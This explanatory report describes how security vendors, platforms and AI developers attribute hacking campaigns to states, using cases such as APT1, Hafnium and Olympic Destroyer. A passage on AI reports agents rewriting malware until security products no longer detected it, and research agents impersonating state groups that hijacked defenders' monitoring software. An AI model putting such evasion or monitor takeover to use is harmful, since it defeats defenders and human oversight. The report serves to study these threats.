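# Private intelligence firms: how they attribute state operations, and whether they could help monitor AI agreements

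## Who produces private intelligence on states

Private intelligence on states comes from company teams that collect evidence on hackers, propagandists and other hostile actors, some of them governments, and then sell their conclusions, publish them or present them in briefings. The practice became widely known in February 2013, when Mandiant, an American company that investigated computer break-ins for its clients, published a report accusing Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army, based in the Pudong district of Shanghai, of stealing from 141 companies over seven years. Mandiant had previously tracked these hackers as APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who stay inside a network for months or years. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), treats that report as the point at which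 private accusations against states became public.

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) compared evidence about a group of intruders, which it called APT1, with public information about Unit 61398. Over two years, the company watched the intruders log in to their staging servers 1,905 times. Nearly all the connections came from Shanghai addresses, and the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 97% of the sessions. One operator, who called himself UglyGorilla, had written publicly about his interest in China's "cyber troops" as early as 2004, and another received a verification text on a Shanghai mobile number. Open sources showed that Unit 61398 trained its people in network operations, required them to know English, and had special fibre-optic lines from China Telecom. Three years earlier, Mandiant had written of the Chinese government that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement".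 This time it offered two possibilities: either APT1 was Unit 61398, or a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was running the same kind of campaign just outside the unit's gates.

According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*, China dismissed the report as groundless. The article also called it unusual for a company to accuse the military directly, when researchers had for years only hinted at its involvement.

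Hackers tend to stop using servers that have been publicly identified, and Dan McWhorter, who ran Mandiant's threat intelligence, admitted in *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (2013) that publishing the report risked much of the company's ability to follow the group. He thought publication was worth the risk because, without a firm link to China, observers could keep dismissing such intrusions as uncoordinated crime. With the report, Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical traces that anyone could use to search a network for APT1, and that buyers of its larger products already had.

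### Four kinds of producer

Mandiant was a security vendor, a company that sells security products or threat reports. So are CrowdStrike in Texas, Kaspersky in Moscow and Palo Alto Networks in California, whose research team is called Unit 42. Vendors collect evidence from the networks of organisations that call them in after a break-in and from the machines that run their software, so what they can see depends on who their customers are. Mandiant found that 87% of APT1's victims had headquarters in English-speaking countries and attributed this to the unit's choice of targets. That may be right, but an American firm whose clients were presumably mostly English-speaking would have found something similar even if the unit had no such preference. Mandiant itself called its figures a lower bound.

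Subscribers and hacking victims pay for private intelligence. A subscription to private threat reports costs six figures, according to *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (Guerrero-Saade, 2018). Victims pay for investigations, as the US Democratic National Committee did when it hired CrowdStrike in 2016 over a break-in. The regular readers are security staff at large companies and in ministries. The public gets the reports that vendors choose to release.

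Google and Microsoft run threat teams because hackers attack their products and also use them to run operations. A platform company can see sign-ins, emails and cloud traffic from a large share of the world's computers; Microsoft counts 84 trillion threat signals a day. It can also respond by closing accounts or patching software. Customers of Windows or a cloud service pay for this without noticing, and the administrators who have to install the patches need the findings most urgently. The distinction between intelligence vendors and platforms is no longer clear, though, because Google now owns Mandiant and sells threat intelligence itself. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report by its Threat Intelligence Group, drew on Mandiant's investigations, activity in Google's Gemini models and the group's separate research.

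AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have the newest teams, and only they can see the requests people send to their models. An intruder who asks a chatbot to help write an attack leaves the request on the developer's servers, possibly before any victim notices. Google, also an AI developer, watched the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and passed some of the results to the telecoms company Verizon for its yearly report on data breaches. These teams publish their reports free of charge, so the developers pay for the work. The readers are mostly officials, journalists and other companies' analysts.

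This view covers only the developer's own service. In the same May report, Google described a tool that criminals had written to exploit a flaw nobody had yet patched. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no conversation to read and had to work from the code. The code had textbook formatting, tutorial-style comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google concluded from these features, with high confidence, that an AI model had helped.

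A fourth kind of firm collects information on physical and commercial activity. Planet Labs sells satellite photographs, others sell customs and shipping records, and Kharon traces who owns a company and whom it trades with. These firms have no access to anyone's network. They sell to governments and to banks, exporters and insurers that need to know whom they are dealing with. Hacking investigators use this sort of evidence too. Mandiant estimated that Unit 61398 had hundreds and perhaps thousands of staff, based largely on the size of its premises, whose main building has twelve storeys and about 130,000 square feet. An AI agreement would have to deal with data centres and chips, so these firms may matter more to it than their small role in hacking investigations suggests.

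Some producers are not companies. The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, for example, has accused the United Arab Emirates of spying on a human rights advocate. Governments, by contrast, have mostly accused one another of intellectual property theft and disruptive attacks, Eichensehr notes.

### The working vocabulary

*Telemetry* is the data that a company's products send back from customers' machines, networks or accounts. It might record, for example, that a laptop opened an attachment and then contacted a server abroad. Under its published attribution rules, Unit 42 gives its own telemetry the top reliability grade by default and lowers the grade where an intruder may have tampered with the logs.

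An *indicator of compromise* is a technical trace, such as a server address or a file's hash, that lets others check whether the same operation hit them. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing one character produces a different one. Server addresses go out of date quickly because intruders can switch servers.

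Analysts gather such traces into an *activity cluster*, a set of intrusions that share tools, infrastructure or habits, whether or not anyone knows who is behind them. In Unit 42's example, three events are enough to form a cluster: a phishing email to a bank, another bank's report of malware with the same hash as the email's attachment, and a blog post tying that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. If Unit 42 suspects a state, it gives the cluster a label like CL-STA-0001. Google labels new clusters UNC, for "uncategorized", under its *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), and Microsoft labels them Storm followed by four digits.

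*Attribution* is a judgement about who carried out or ordered an operation, such as Mandiant's conclusion that APT1 was Unit 61398, or a finding that an ordinary criminal gang had broken into a hospital. An attribution's *confidence level* is its stated strength, usually low, moderate or high. For example, Microsoft's *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021) attributed attacks on the company's email server software "with high confidence" to hackers Microsoft called Hafnium, and in the same sentence described Hafnium as "assessed to be state-sponsored and operating out of China".

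### Three claims in one sentence

Microsoft attributed the attacks with high confidence to a group called Hafnium, but said only that the group was "assessed" to be linked to the Chinese state. Readers can easily mistake this for high confidence that China was responsible.

Reports of this kind can claim that certain intrusions belong together, that a particular group carried them out, and that a state ordered them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

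An analyst can link intrusions to one another without identifying the culprit. In its appendix on method, Mandiant compares this to a run of burglaries, where forensic scientists can tell from the evidence left behind that one thief committed several of them, even if they don't know who the thief is. A shared hacking tool is weak evidence of a link if anyone can download it, and much stronger evidence if it was custom-built and has turned up nowhere else. Mandiant would still not rely on the tool alone, because groups share tools, people move between groups, and several groups may hire the same freelancer.

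Attributing an attack to a group can mean two different things. Mandiant tied its cluster of intrusions to an organisation with a headquarters and a recruitment policy, which exists whether or not anyone tracks it. Microsoft attributed the 2021 attacks to Hafnium, its own name for a set of hackers, because the victims and methods fitted. An attribution like Microsoft's does little more than group the attacks with a larger set of intrusions, so it can be correct without identifying the hackers.

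Mandiant argued that the Chinese state ordered the thefts because China watches its internet so closely that the government could hardly have missed a campaign of this size, and because the army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. Its wording ranges from "likely government-sponsored" in the summary to a flat statement elsewhere that the Party tasks the army with the thefts. Tracing an attack to a military unit leaves little doubt about state direction, since soldiers in a purpose-built headquarters are unlikely to be freelancing for years. Tracing one to contractors or patriotic volunteers can leave much more. A finding may also not identify any state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes one such finding, which Google reported in November 2026. "Russian-speaking" doesn't identify a state, because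 people speak Russian in many countries.

The names firms give hacking groups add to the confusion. Microsoft gives every group that it ties to China the surname Typhoon, which its guide says indicates "origin or attribution to China", so readers can't tell from the name whether the hackers live there or work for the government. Google's new scheme does something similar with the word Castle. Every later mention of such a name repeats the country without the firm's level of confidence in the attribution. Each firm also uses its own names. The Council on Foreign Relations' *PLA Unit 61398* gives half a dozen other names for APT1, including Comment Crew and Byzantine Candor. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have since matched more than 80 of their groups, but Google warns that exact matches are rare because no two organisations see the same things.

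### From a blog post to a courtroom

Businesses and ministries use company findings to assess geopolitical risk, meaning how another state's behaviour might hurt them. The Hafnium post shows how the findings reach these assessments.

Microsoft published its attribution on 2 March 2021, together with fixes for four flaws that the attackers had been using. Within a day Rapid7 (2021), another security vendor, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws on a mass scale and told users to install the updates as an emergency. It quoted Microsoft on who was responsible.

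The security press then picked up the attribution. By 5 March, *HAFNIUM Actively Exploiting Exchange Server Vulnerabilities* (2021), in the security staff newsletter SANS NewsBites, called Hafnium "a state-sponsored threat actor operating from China", dropping the word "assessed" that had been used three days earlier. The same issue reported that the US cybersecurity agency had ordered action on the flaws.

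Insurers have a narrower interest in such findings. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks and to set out how insurer and client will decide which state was responsible. Victims may gain or lose from such findings. Guerrero-Saade complains that breached companies pay investigators to call the attacker "sophisticated", so that an ordinary failure looks like an act of God and nobody is liable. But a company's policy might not cover the attack if the sophisticated attacker turns out to be a government.

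Governments usually take longer than private firms to attribute an operation. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for the DNC break-in in June 2016, and other firms soon agreed. The US government did the same in October and imposed sanctions in December. Eichensehr traces the case through to the indictment of Russian intelligence officers in July 2018 and statements from Britain, Australia and New Zealand that October.

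Official documents sometimes adopt a company's label for a group. In August 2023 Microsoft described a China-based group, Flax Typhoon, that was spying on dozens of organisations in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group* named Flax Typhoon as the group behind break-ins at US organisations and announced sanctions on a Beijing firm, Integrity Technology Group, for its part in them. Reuters' *US issues cybersecurity sanctions against China's Integrity Technology* (2025) noted that the FBI's director had accused the firm the year before, and that Chinese officials had then accused Washington and its allies of jumping to an unwarranted conclusion. Within about a week of the sanctions, Kharon was providing private intelligence on the firm to a different set of customers, pointing out that its shares trade in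 Shanghai, which investors' compliance offices need to know.

A US grand jury indicted Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, over the Hafnium campaign in November 2023. The indictment stayed sealed until Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025. The Justice Department used Microsoft's name for the campaign in its announcement, but went much further than Microsoft had by alleging that officers of the Ministry of State Security's Shanghai bureau directed the hacking. Italy extradited Xu in April 2026. He has pleaded not guilty and insists that the Italian police detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

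## How a company works out who was behind an operation

Company analysts may have begun the work behind charges like those against Xu Zewei years earlier, with a few log entries and one odd file. For a long time, a few experienced researchers in each firm decided who was responsible for an operation. Unit 42 called that unsustainable in July 2025, when it published the rules its own analysts follow. Under those rules, analysts can move an operation from a loose cluster to a temporary group and then to a named one, and they need more evidence at each stage.

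### From traces to a named group

Analysts start with the server addresses, web domains, malware and typed commands the intruders used, along with details such as the victims' industries and the dates of the break-ins. Unit 42 usually wants at least two related events before it groups them into a cluster, and the analyst must write down why the resemblance is more than coincidence.

Analysts then grade every item using the Admiralty System, a scale from military intelligence. A letter from A to F rates the source, and a separate number from 1 to 6 rates the information, because a reliable source can still pass on doubtful information. An item graded A2 counts for much more than one graded C3. A server address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services. The analyst can raise the grade if the address is written into the malware itself and infected machines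 are contacting it.

Unit 42 may promote a cluster to a "temporary threat group" after observing it for at least six months. It must be confident that a single actor is responsible, even if it has no idea who. The wait helps to weed out unrelated attacks that happen to look alike, and the company can shorten it when one big incident produces a lot of evidence. General similarities, such as stealing passwords, no longer count for much at this stage because many groups share them. Analysts instead compare exact commands, tool settings and the way the intruders register domains. They also look for abrupt changes in method or targets, which may mean that the cluster combines the activity of two actors.

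Giving a group a proper name requires high confidence and several pieces of evidence on each corner of the Diamond Model, a standard way to describe an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. A review board from several research teams then questions the case. This process can take years. Unit 42 first wrote about the Bookworm malware in 2015, tied that activity to a group it calls Stately Taurus in 2023, and finished linking the malware to the group only in 2025, after noticing that a Bookworm variant and Stately Taurus shared infrastructure.

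### What each kind of signal is worth

Malware is the signal reports mention most. The *Threat Attribution Framework*, published in 2026 by TrendAI, a unit of the security vendor Trend Micro, grades a custom-built loader (a small program that brings in the rest of the malware) A2, because it takes effort to build and groups tend to reuse such tools across campaigns. Programs also carry leftovers from the machine that built them, such as file paths, language settings and debugging text. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, points out in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* that a careful developer can remove all of these.

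A single internet address is weak evidence of who ran an operation, but infrastructure becomes strong evidence when the same people repeatedly pay for it. Zeltser's example is the US indictment of twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the DNC break-in. The intruders had paid for the servers and domains from one pool of bitcoin, and had used the same hosting for the break-in and for the invented personas that leaked the documents.

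An operation's targets are mostly useful for ruling out suspects. A gang that makes its money by attacking online shops is unlikely to have broken into telecoms companies and military networks. But groups sometimes depart from their usual targets, and more than one state may want the same secrets.

The hours when intruders are active are weaker evidence of their location than they seem. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on the Russian vendor Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, charted when intruders launched programs on a computer at a South Korean ski hotel in 2018. Most of the activity fell outside Korean office hours, but Kaspersky could not tell whether the intruders lived in another time zone or just wanted to avoid being noticed.

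Language clues can also be faked. The Chinese keyboard settings that Mandiant found in APT1's sessions were useful evidence, but anyone can change a keyboard setting or paste in a foreign phrase. Timo Steffens, who investigated intrusions for Germany's federal cybersecurity office and wrote a book on attribution, told The Record in *Cyber Attribution Is More Art Than Science* that planted text is often translated so badly that investigators can tell it is fake.

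Unit 42 also looks for mistakes, which it treats almost as fingerprints. Examples include repeated typos in commands, servers left open to visitors, and a developer's nickname left in a file. The journalist Brian Krebs followed the handle "Judische" through years of forum posts to the same person's other nickname, "Waifu", in an investigation that contributed to an arrest in Canada. But TrendAI grades a reused handle only B2, because somebody else may have bought or borrowed it.

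Unit 42 and TrendAI give analysts different amounts of freedom with these grades. Unit 42's staff can move a grade up or down if they explain why. TrendAI fixes the grade in advance, so that analysts with the same evidence reach the same score and can't adjust it to fit a suspect they favour. The drawback is that a lone server address stays at D4 even when it is built into the malware, and the analyst has to collect other evidence to make the point.

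### Testing the rival explanations

An analyst who already suspects a group will find evidence that fits. The usual remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible culprit, then takes each signal in turn and notes which culprits it fits and which it counts against. A signal that fits all of them doesn't help identify the culprit, however striking it looks. Activity during Moscow office hours, for example, fits a Russian state agency, a Russian criminal gang and anyone working in Istanbul, which is in the same time zone.

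TrendAI builds this test into its scoring. Its analysts must construct the strongest alternative explanation they can, and if the evidence cannot rule it out, the confidence level stays the same. Zeltser adds that a report should name the alternatives the evidence could not rule out and say what would change the analysts' minds.

The last step is to assign a confidence level. Unit 42 combines its considerations into one assessment and words it by the standard that US intelligence agencies use. Microsoft keeps a group under a temporary label until it has high confidence about the origin or identity of the people behind it. Either is enough, and a firm can be sure of the country without knowing which agency or contractor did the work. Steffens thinks this is normal, because the industry is good at naming countries but finds it really hard to identify organisations and individuals.

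### Why three matching signals may be worth only one

Zeltser, Unit 42 and TrendAI all say that confidence should grow as signals converge. How much it should grow can depend heavily on whether the signals are independent.

Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, analysts put the odds that state A was responsible at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They might get this from A's share of past attacks on similar victims. Now they find three signals. The malware resembles A's, the servers are set up the way A sets them up, and the intruders typed commands in the order A's operators prefer. Say that each signal is four times as likely to turn up if A did it as if somebody else did. If the three are independent, the analysts multiply:

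1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

The odds are now 16 to 1 in favour of A, or about 94%. Most firms would call that high confidence.

But suppose that all three signals come from one toolkit, which A uses and which other groups have got hold of. The kit contains the malware, configures the server and runs the commands in a fixed order. Once the analysts know that the intruders used the kit, the second and third signals were bound to appear and say nothing new. The factor of 4 applies once:

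1/4 × 4 = 1

That leaves odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. The list of evidence in the report would be just as long.

Most real cases presumably fall between the two. If the second and third signals each multiplied the odds by 1.5 rather than 4, the odds would come to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Unit 42 and TrendAI both ask for corroboration from independent sources, but neither published framework has a rule for how much to discount two pieces of evidence that may share an origin, so the analyst and the review board decide.

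The possibility of forgery also limits how much a single match can prove. Suppose analysts find a trace previously seen only in A's malware. Its factor is the chance of seeing it if A is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if somebody else is. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that another culprit would have planted the trace, that second chance is at least 1 in 20, so the factor is at most 20, however rare the trace is. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the analysts could get to 5 to 1 at best, or 83%. They would also have to consider that anyone who planted one trace probably planted others.

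### Olympic Destroyer

The best-known test of attribution came on 9 February 2018. As the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware was wiping the servers that ran the Games' network. The stadium wifi failed, and so did the official app that held people's tickets. Staff worked through the night and restored the systems shortly before 8 a.m.

Researchers at Talos, the threat team of the network equipment maker Cisco, named the malware Olympic Destroyer. It contained many clues, which pointed to three countries.

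| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a file called evtchk.txt, much like file names from the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank | Lazarus (North Korea) | Researchers had already published those file names |
| Wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | Researchers had published this routine too |
| Shares 18.5% of its code with a password stealer | APT3 (China) | Both borrowed from Mimikatz, a free tool |
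| Shares a function for making encryption keys | APT10 (China) | Only a single function matched |
| Contains structures from a leaked exploit and never uses them | The makers of NotPetya (Russia) | The exploit's code was public |

Some of these clues may not have been planted. Hackers of every nationality use Mimikatz, and the unused structures may be left over from a feature that the developers dropped. The clues still misled people. Three days after the attack, the Israeli firm Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. Microsoft reported signs of a leaked exploit, EternalRomance, in the malware and withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, from 14 February, found small overlaps with Lazarus code but did not attribute the attack to anyone. It blamed the confusion on analysts who set the bar for similarity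 too low, since a few shared functions could then link the same file to China, North Korea or Russia.

Kaspersky had meanwhile found much stronger evidence. Microsoft's standard tool for assembling Windows programs adds a little-known block of data, the Rich header, to each program, listing the compilers and versions used to build it. On 13 February, Kaspersky saw that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component exactly matched one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file in its collection. Under most frameworks this was excellent evidence, because the match was rare and few people knew about the header.

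The match with Lazarus bothered some of Kaspersky's analysts because little else fitted. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 characters or more, and the password here was "123". North Korea had also sent Kim Jong-un's sister to the ceremony. So the analysts checked the header against the program it was supposed to describe. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* reports that the header listed the parts of a program built with Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's programming software from the 1990s. But the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and it began with start-up instructions that only the 2010 version produces. No ordinary build could have produced both the header and the code, which meant that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

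A second copy of the wiper, which someone had uploaded from France, supported this. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on the ski hotels. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay, apparently in a hurry to do damage before the ceremony, and they seem to have forgotten to fake the header, which was genuine in this copy.

Proving the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who the forger was. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used a VPN service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had also used. It could not decide whether the attackers were Sofacy or someone framing Sofacy.

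Michael Matonis, an analyst at the American firm FireEye, got further by studying the attackers' booby-trapped Word documents instead of the malware. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the story on the podcast Darknet Diaries. Matonis started with a document that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets months earlier, and searched for others made with the same tool. Some had gone to Ukrainian companies, government agencies and LGBT activists, which were odd targets for North Korea or China. He then traced the web domains that the documents contacted, every IP address those domains had ever used, and the other domains at those addresses. After a few steps he found account-loginserve.com, which he remembered from an FBI alert about the hackers who had attacked American state election boards in 2016.

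The podcast's description of the domain as a smoking gun is a little strong, because unrelated customers often share a server address and a link several steps long can be an accident. The domain was persuasive together with the Ukrainian targets, and the two pieces of evidence did not obviously come from a common source. In July 2018 a US indictment attributed the election-board hacks to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

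Public accusations over the Olympics did not come until October 2020, when the US Department of Justice charged six officers of Unit 74455 with this and other attacks and said that two of them had written parts of Olympic Destroyer (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The charges have not been tested in court. On the same day, the UK government said that the unit was at least 95% likely to be responsible, and that it had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese (*UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games*, 2020).

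Steffens finds the case somewhat reassuring. He knows of no group that has planted false evidence consistently across its malware, servers, domain registrations and other traces. He says forgers tend to work on only one or two of these, usually the malware, because that is where the industry looks. He may be right, but a forgery that was consistent everywhere would have been recorded as a successful attribution, so he would not have heard of it. Hackers can also learn from published research, and since 2018 they have known that a fake Rich header has to match the code. Cisco Talos also worried that an accused state could cite outside researchers' mistaken reports to support its denial.

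### One group, many names

The British statement listed nine other names for Unit 74455, among them Sandworm, VoodooBear, Telebots and Industroyer. Industroyer is also the name of a piece of malware. Anyone combining what several firms know about the unit must first work out which names refer to the same people.

In *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025), Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador tried to do this for the whole industry. The title refers to the ancient names for the evening star and the morning star, which both turned out to be Venus. From 15 public sources they gathered 13,371 threat reports, the naming schemes of 17 vendors, and 3,287 group names. They also had eight lists matching group names to their aliases.

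The tool first standardizes the names, so that "APT 32" and "apt32" become one entry, and removes any stray "The" or "Group" from either end. It assigns each name to a vendor where it can. Then it draws a graph in which each name is a point, and a line joins two names if any of the lists treats them as aliases. Names connected to one another, directly or through others, count as one group.

The 3,287 names fell into 977 groups, of which 62% had a single name and 90% had four or fewer. The confusion is concentrated in a few famous groups, the 2% with 15 or more names. Groups tended to have more names when there were more reports about them (a correlation of 0.92) and when more vendors wrote about them (0.88). These heavily studied groups tend to be the state-linked ones that governments care about.

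Roa and colleagues accepted every list as published, so their graph also shows how reliable the industry's public cross-references are. One source treats "Grizzly Steppe" as an alias of both APT28 and APT29, but these are separate Russian groups, and Grizzly Steppe was the American government's name for an operation that involved both. Two unrelated campaigns called Operation Daybreak caused a similar merger, although the encyclopedia that recorded them explicitly describes them as different. The largest group in the graph has more than 500 names, mostly Chinese, but it also contains the North Korean group Lazarus. The North Korean names are joined to the rest by a single link, from one vendor's profile that equates "Dark Seoul" with "Bronze Edison". Removing that link eliminates almost 35% of the alias pairs in the group. Roa and colleagues don't say that the vendor was wrong, because public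 information is not enough to tell.

Some of the confusion about hacking groups comes from the process of attribution itself. Analysts at first attributed all activity involving the Winnti malware to a single "Winnti Group", and later found that several groups were using it. Temporary labels also survive after a firm has settled on a final name, because old reports use them. Steffens compares hacking groups to painters' workshops, where assistants come and go and several people may work on one canvas. If he is right, even knowing exactly who did what would not settle where one group ends and the next begins.

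A standard list of group names would still help, and the open-source project MISP has proposed rules for one. Roa and colleagues doubt that vendors could make it work, because each vendor has different telemetry (the data its software collects from customers' machines). An intrusion happens once, on particular machines, and a vendor with no software on them at the time can't go back and observe it. One firm may therefore see a single group where another sees two, or none. To settle whether their groups are the same, the firms would have to show each other customers' data. They have commercial reasons not to, and in many countries national security law forbids it.

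If two companies accuse the same group, the second may have examined its own evidence, or it may have matched its name for the group to the first company's using a public list that relies on one source. Readers usually can't tell which, so it is hard for them to judge how much the agreement adds.

### What AI does to the old signals

Analysts used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, since few others could pay for custom tools and a team to run long campaigns against many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. The users Anthropic had banned included a political activist working with stolen access keys, criminals operating separately, and a state spy. Each had kept up a campaign against several victims, which a year earlier would have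 taken many skilled people.

Suppose one of the three signals in the earlier calculation was sophistication, which was once four times as common in A's operations as in other people's. If everyone can now run sophisticated operations, that factor drops from 4 to 1. Even with the other two signals fully independent, the odds fall from 16:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

AI also disrupts the continuity that clusters depend on. Anthropic describes an operator it calls GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until none of the products detected it. File hashes are useless against malware like that, and comparing code may not be much better.

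Anthropic linked this operator to Russian state espionage even though the malware gave no clue to who was behind it. One of the people involved was a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", and the targets were mostly Ukrainian officials, soldiers and drone makers. Anthropic says only that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group, so part of its case relies on other people's work.

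AI may also make it easier to impersonate a group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five state-linked groups, three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The instructions came from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and the groups known to use them, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The agents attacked two practice networks, one office and one military, that other AI agents defended. They broke into the office network in all ten attempts and failed against the military one in all ten. In the ten successful attacks, between 55% and 80% of the techniques an agent used were on ATT&CK's list for the group it was imitating.

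Balassone and colleagues conclude from this that attribution by technique is breaking down, since anyone with the right model could pass for a state group. The results don't seem to support quite so strong a conclusion. Groups' lists of techniques overlap a good deal, so an agent might score fairly well against a group it was not imitating. The measure also covers only techniques, and the practice networks had no history of rented servers, no payments and no choice of victim, which were the kinds of evidence that gave Matonis his answer. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI systems of this kind. The most useful result may be that in eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to send commands, which none of the five groups' profiles had told them to do. Investigators who saw this in several real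 intrusions might put them in one cluster, even if the intruders had only the model in common.

### Language models as analysts

Researchers have also tried using language models for attribution, and the results depend heavily on the test. According to a survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), GPT-4o scored 91% on a 2,000-question multiple-choice cybersecurity exam, on which human experts averaged 72%. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is closer to an analyst's job. It draws on the work of Microsoft's security staff, from sorting 488 articles to drafting full reports, and scores what a model writes about a hacking group from 1 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. According to the survey, no model met analysts' standards for telling complex groups apart.

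Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, were more hopeful. They gave ordinary statistical classifiers and ChatGPT the traces of a destructive attack on the Ukrainian government in January 2022, which investigators had already attributed to the GRU's Unit 29155. The traces partly resembled those of Sandworm, another GRU unit. The case for Unit 29155 became strong especially when the researchers gave the language model extra training or additional intelligence. They conclude that a properly tuned model can solve the attribution problem. One attack whose answer was already known is weak support for that conclusion, and an investigator on a fresh case would lack the sort of information the model needed. Mistaking Unit 29155 for Sandworm would still have identified the right country.

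Scoring can also make the models look better than they are. *AURA* (2025), a system of cooperating language-model agents, names both a group and a country, and its test also measures how often the right group was among its first two guesses. That is reasonable for a tool that gives an analyst a shortlist, but not for making an accusation. AURA ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models, which are long out of date, so its results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Overconfidence may be a more lasting problem. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave inconsistent attributions and were too sure of them, especially when they had few labelled examples.

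These tests have begun to include false flags. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a task in which the model answers yes or no to whether a trace is deliberately misleading, for example because someone planted text to imitate another group's tools. Kaspersky's analysts had a harder task, because nobody had told them that the header might be fake.

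The most recent test, *APTInvestBench*, covers the step before naming the attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 56 attacks from published reports, with 16.4 million log records, and turned them into 370 cases with logs of varying completeness. Eleven language models had to follow up unconfirmed leads and write a report citing the exact records behind each claim. On average, the models found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could have revealed, but their citations were good enough to support only 25.0%. Someone checking such a report against the logs would be unable to confirm much of what the model had found.

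## How often company attributions have held up

Nobody knows how often companies name the right culprit, because there is no list of correct answers to check their attributions against. After an intrusion, the attackers may be the only people who know who did it, as Florian Egloff points out in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (2020). Accused states deny responsibility whether or not they are guilty, and victims often keep the break-in secret, so a company that blames the wrong state may never find out.

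A few famous cases allow some checking. They are a poor sample of the routine attributions that vendors sell to subscribers, because they became famous for being large, embarrassing or politically useful. But they show what kinds of mistakes companies make and who tends to notice.

### Four ways to check a company

Leaked internal documents are the strongest check on a company's attribution. The hackers wrote them for their own use, so neither the company nor any government helped produce them. They are very rare, though, and a leaker can forge files or leave some out. The firm that made the original accusations also usually matches the documents to them itself.

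Indictments that name individual officers come next. With a court's approval, prosecutors can make email and hosting providers hand over records, which no security company can do, and they have to prepare for a possible trial. John Carlin, in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks* (2014), said that the first American charges against state hackers had the "independence and credibility of our criminal justice system" behind them. Both qualities are limited, because a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, the accused rarely come to court, and companies may have supplied some of the evidence. When the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking in March 2025, it thanked Microsoft, Mandiant, PwC and the security firm Volexity for helping with the investigations.

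Trials would be a better test, but there are hardly any. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, lists 19 notable cross-border attacks and how each was attributed. The list includes one criminal trial, held in West Germany in 1990 over a break-in that system administrator Cliff Stoll had noticed at a Californian laboratory in 1986. The case against Xu Zewei, whom Italy extradited over the Hafnium campaign, could also go to trial.

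Government statements are weaker than indictments because they usually come with less evidence. An intelligence agency may have intercepted the attackers' messages or have a source in their office, and no company can match that. But the public can't tell whether the agency had such evidence or relied mostly on the vendors' reports. Egloff thinks that governments could at first build on what companies had already said about both the Democratic National Committee (DNC) hack and NotPetya, a destructive attack on Ukraine in 2017. Many governments can also back the same attribution without each investigating. Kenny (2020), in *Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations*, counts five states that attributed NotPetya to Russia and eight more that supported them. One of the eight, New Zealand, made no assessment of its own.

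Agreement among vendors is the weakest check, since one firm may only be repeating another. It is stronger evidence when the second firm has its own data from the victims or had reason to prefer a different answer.

### Accusations that later evidence supported

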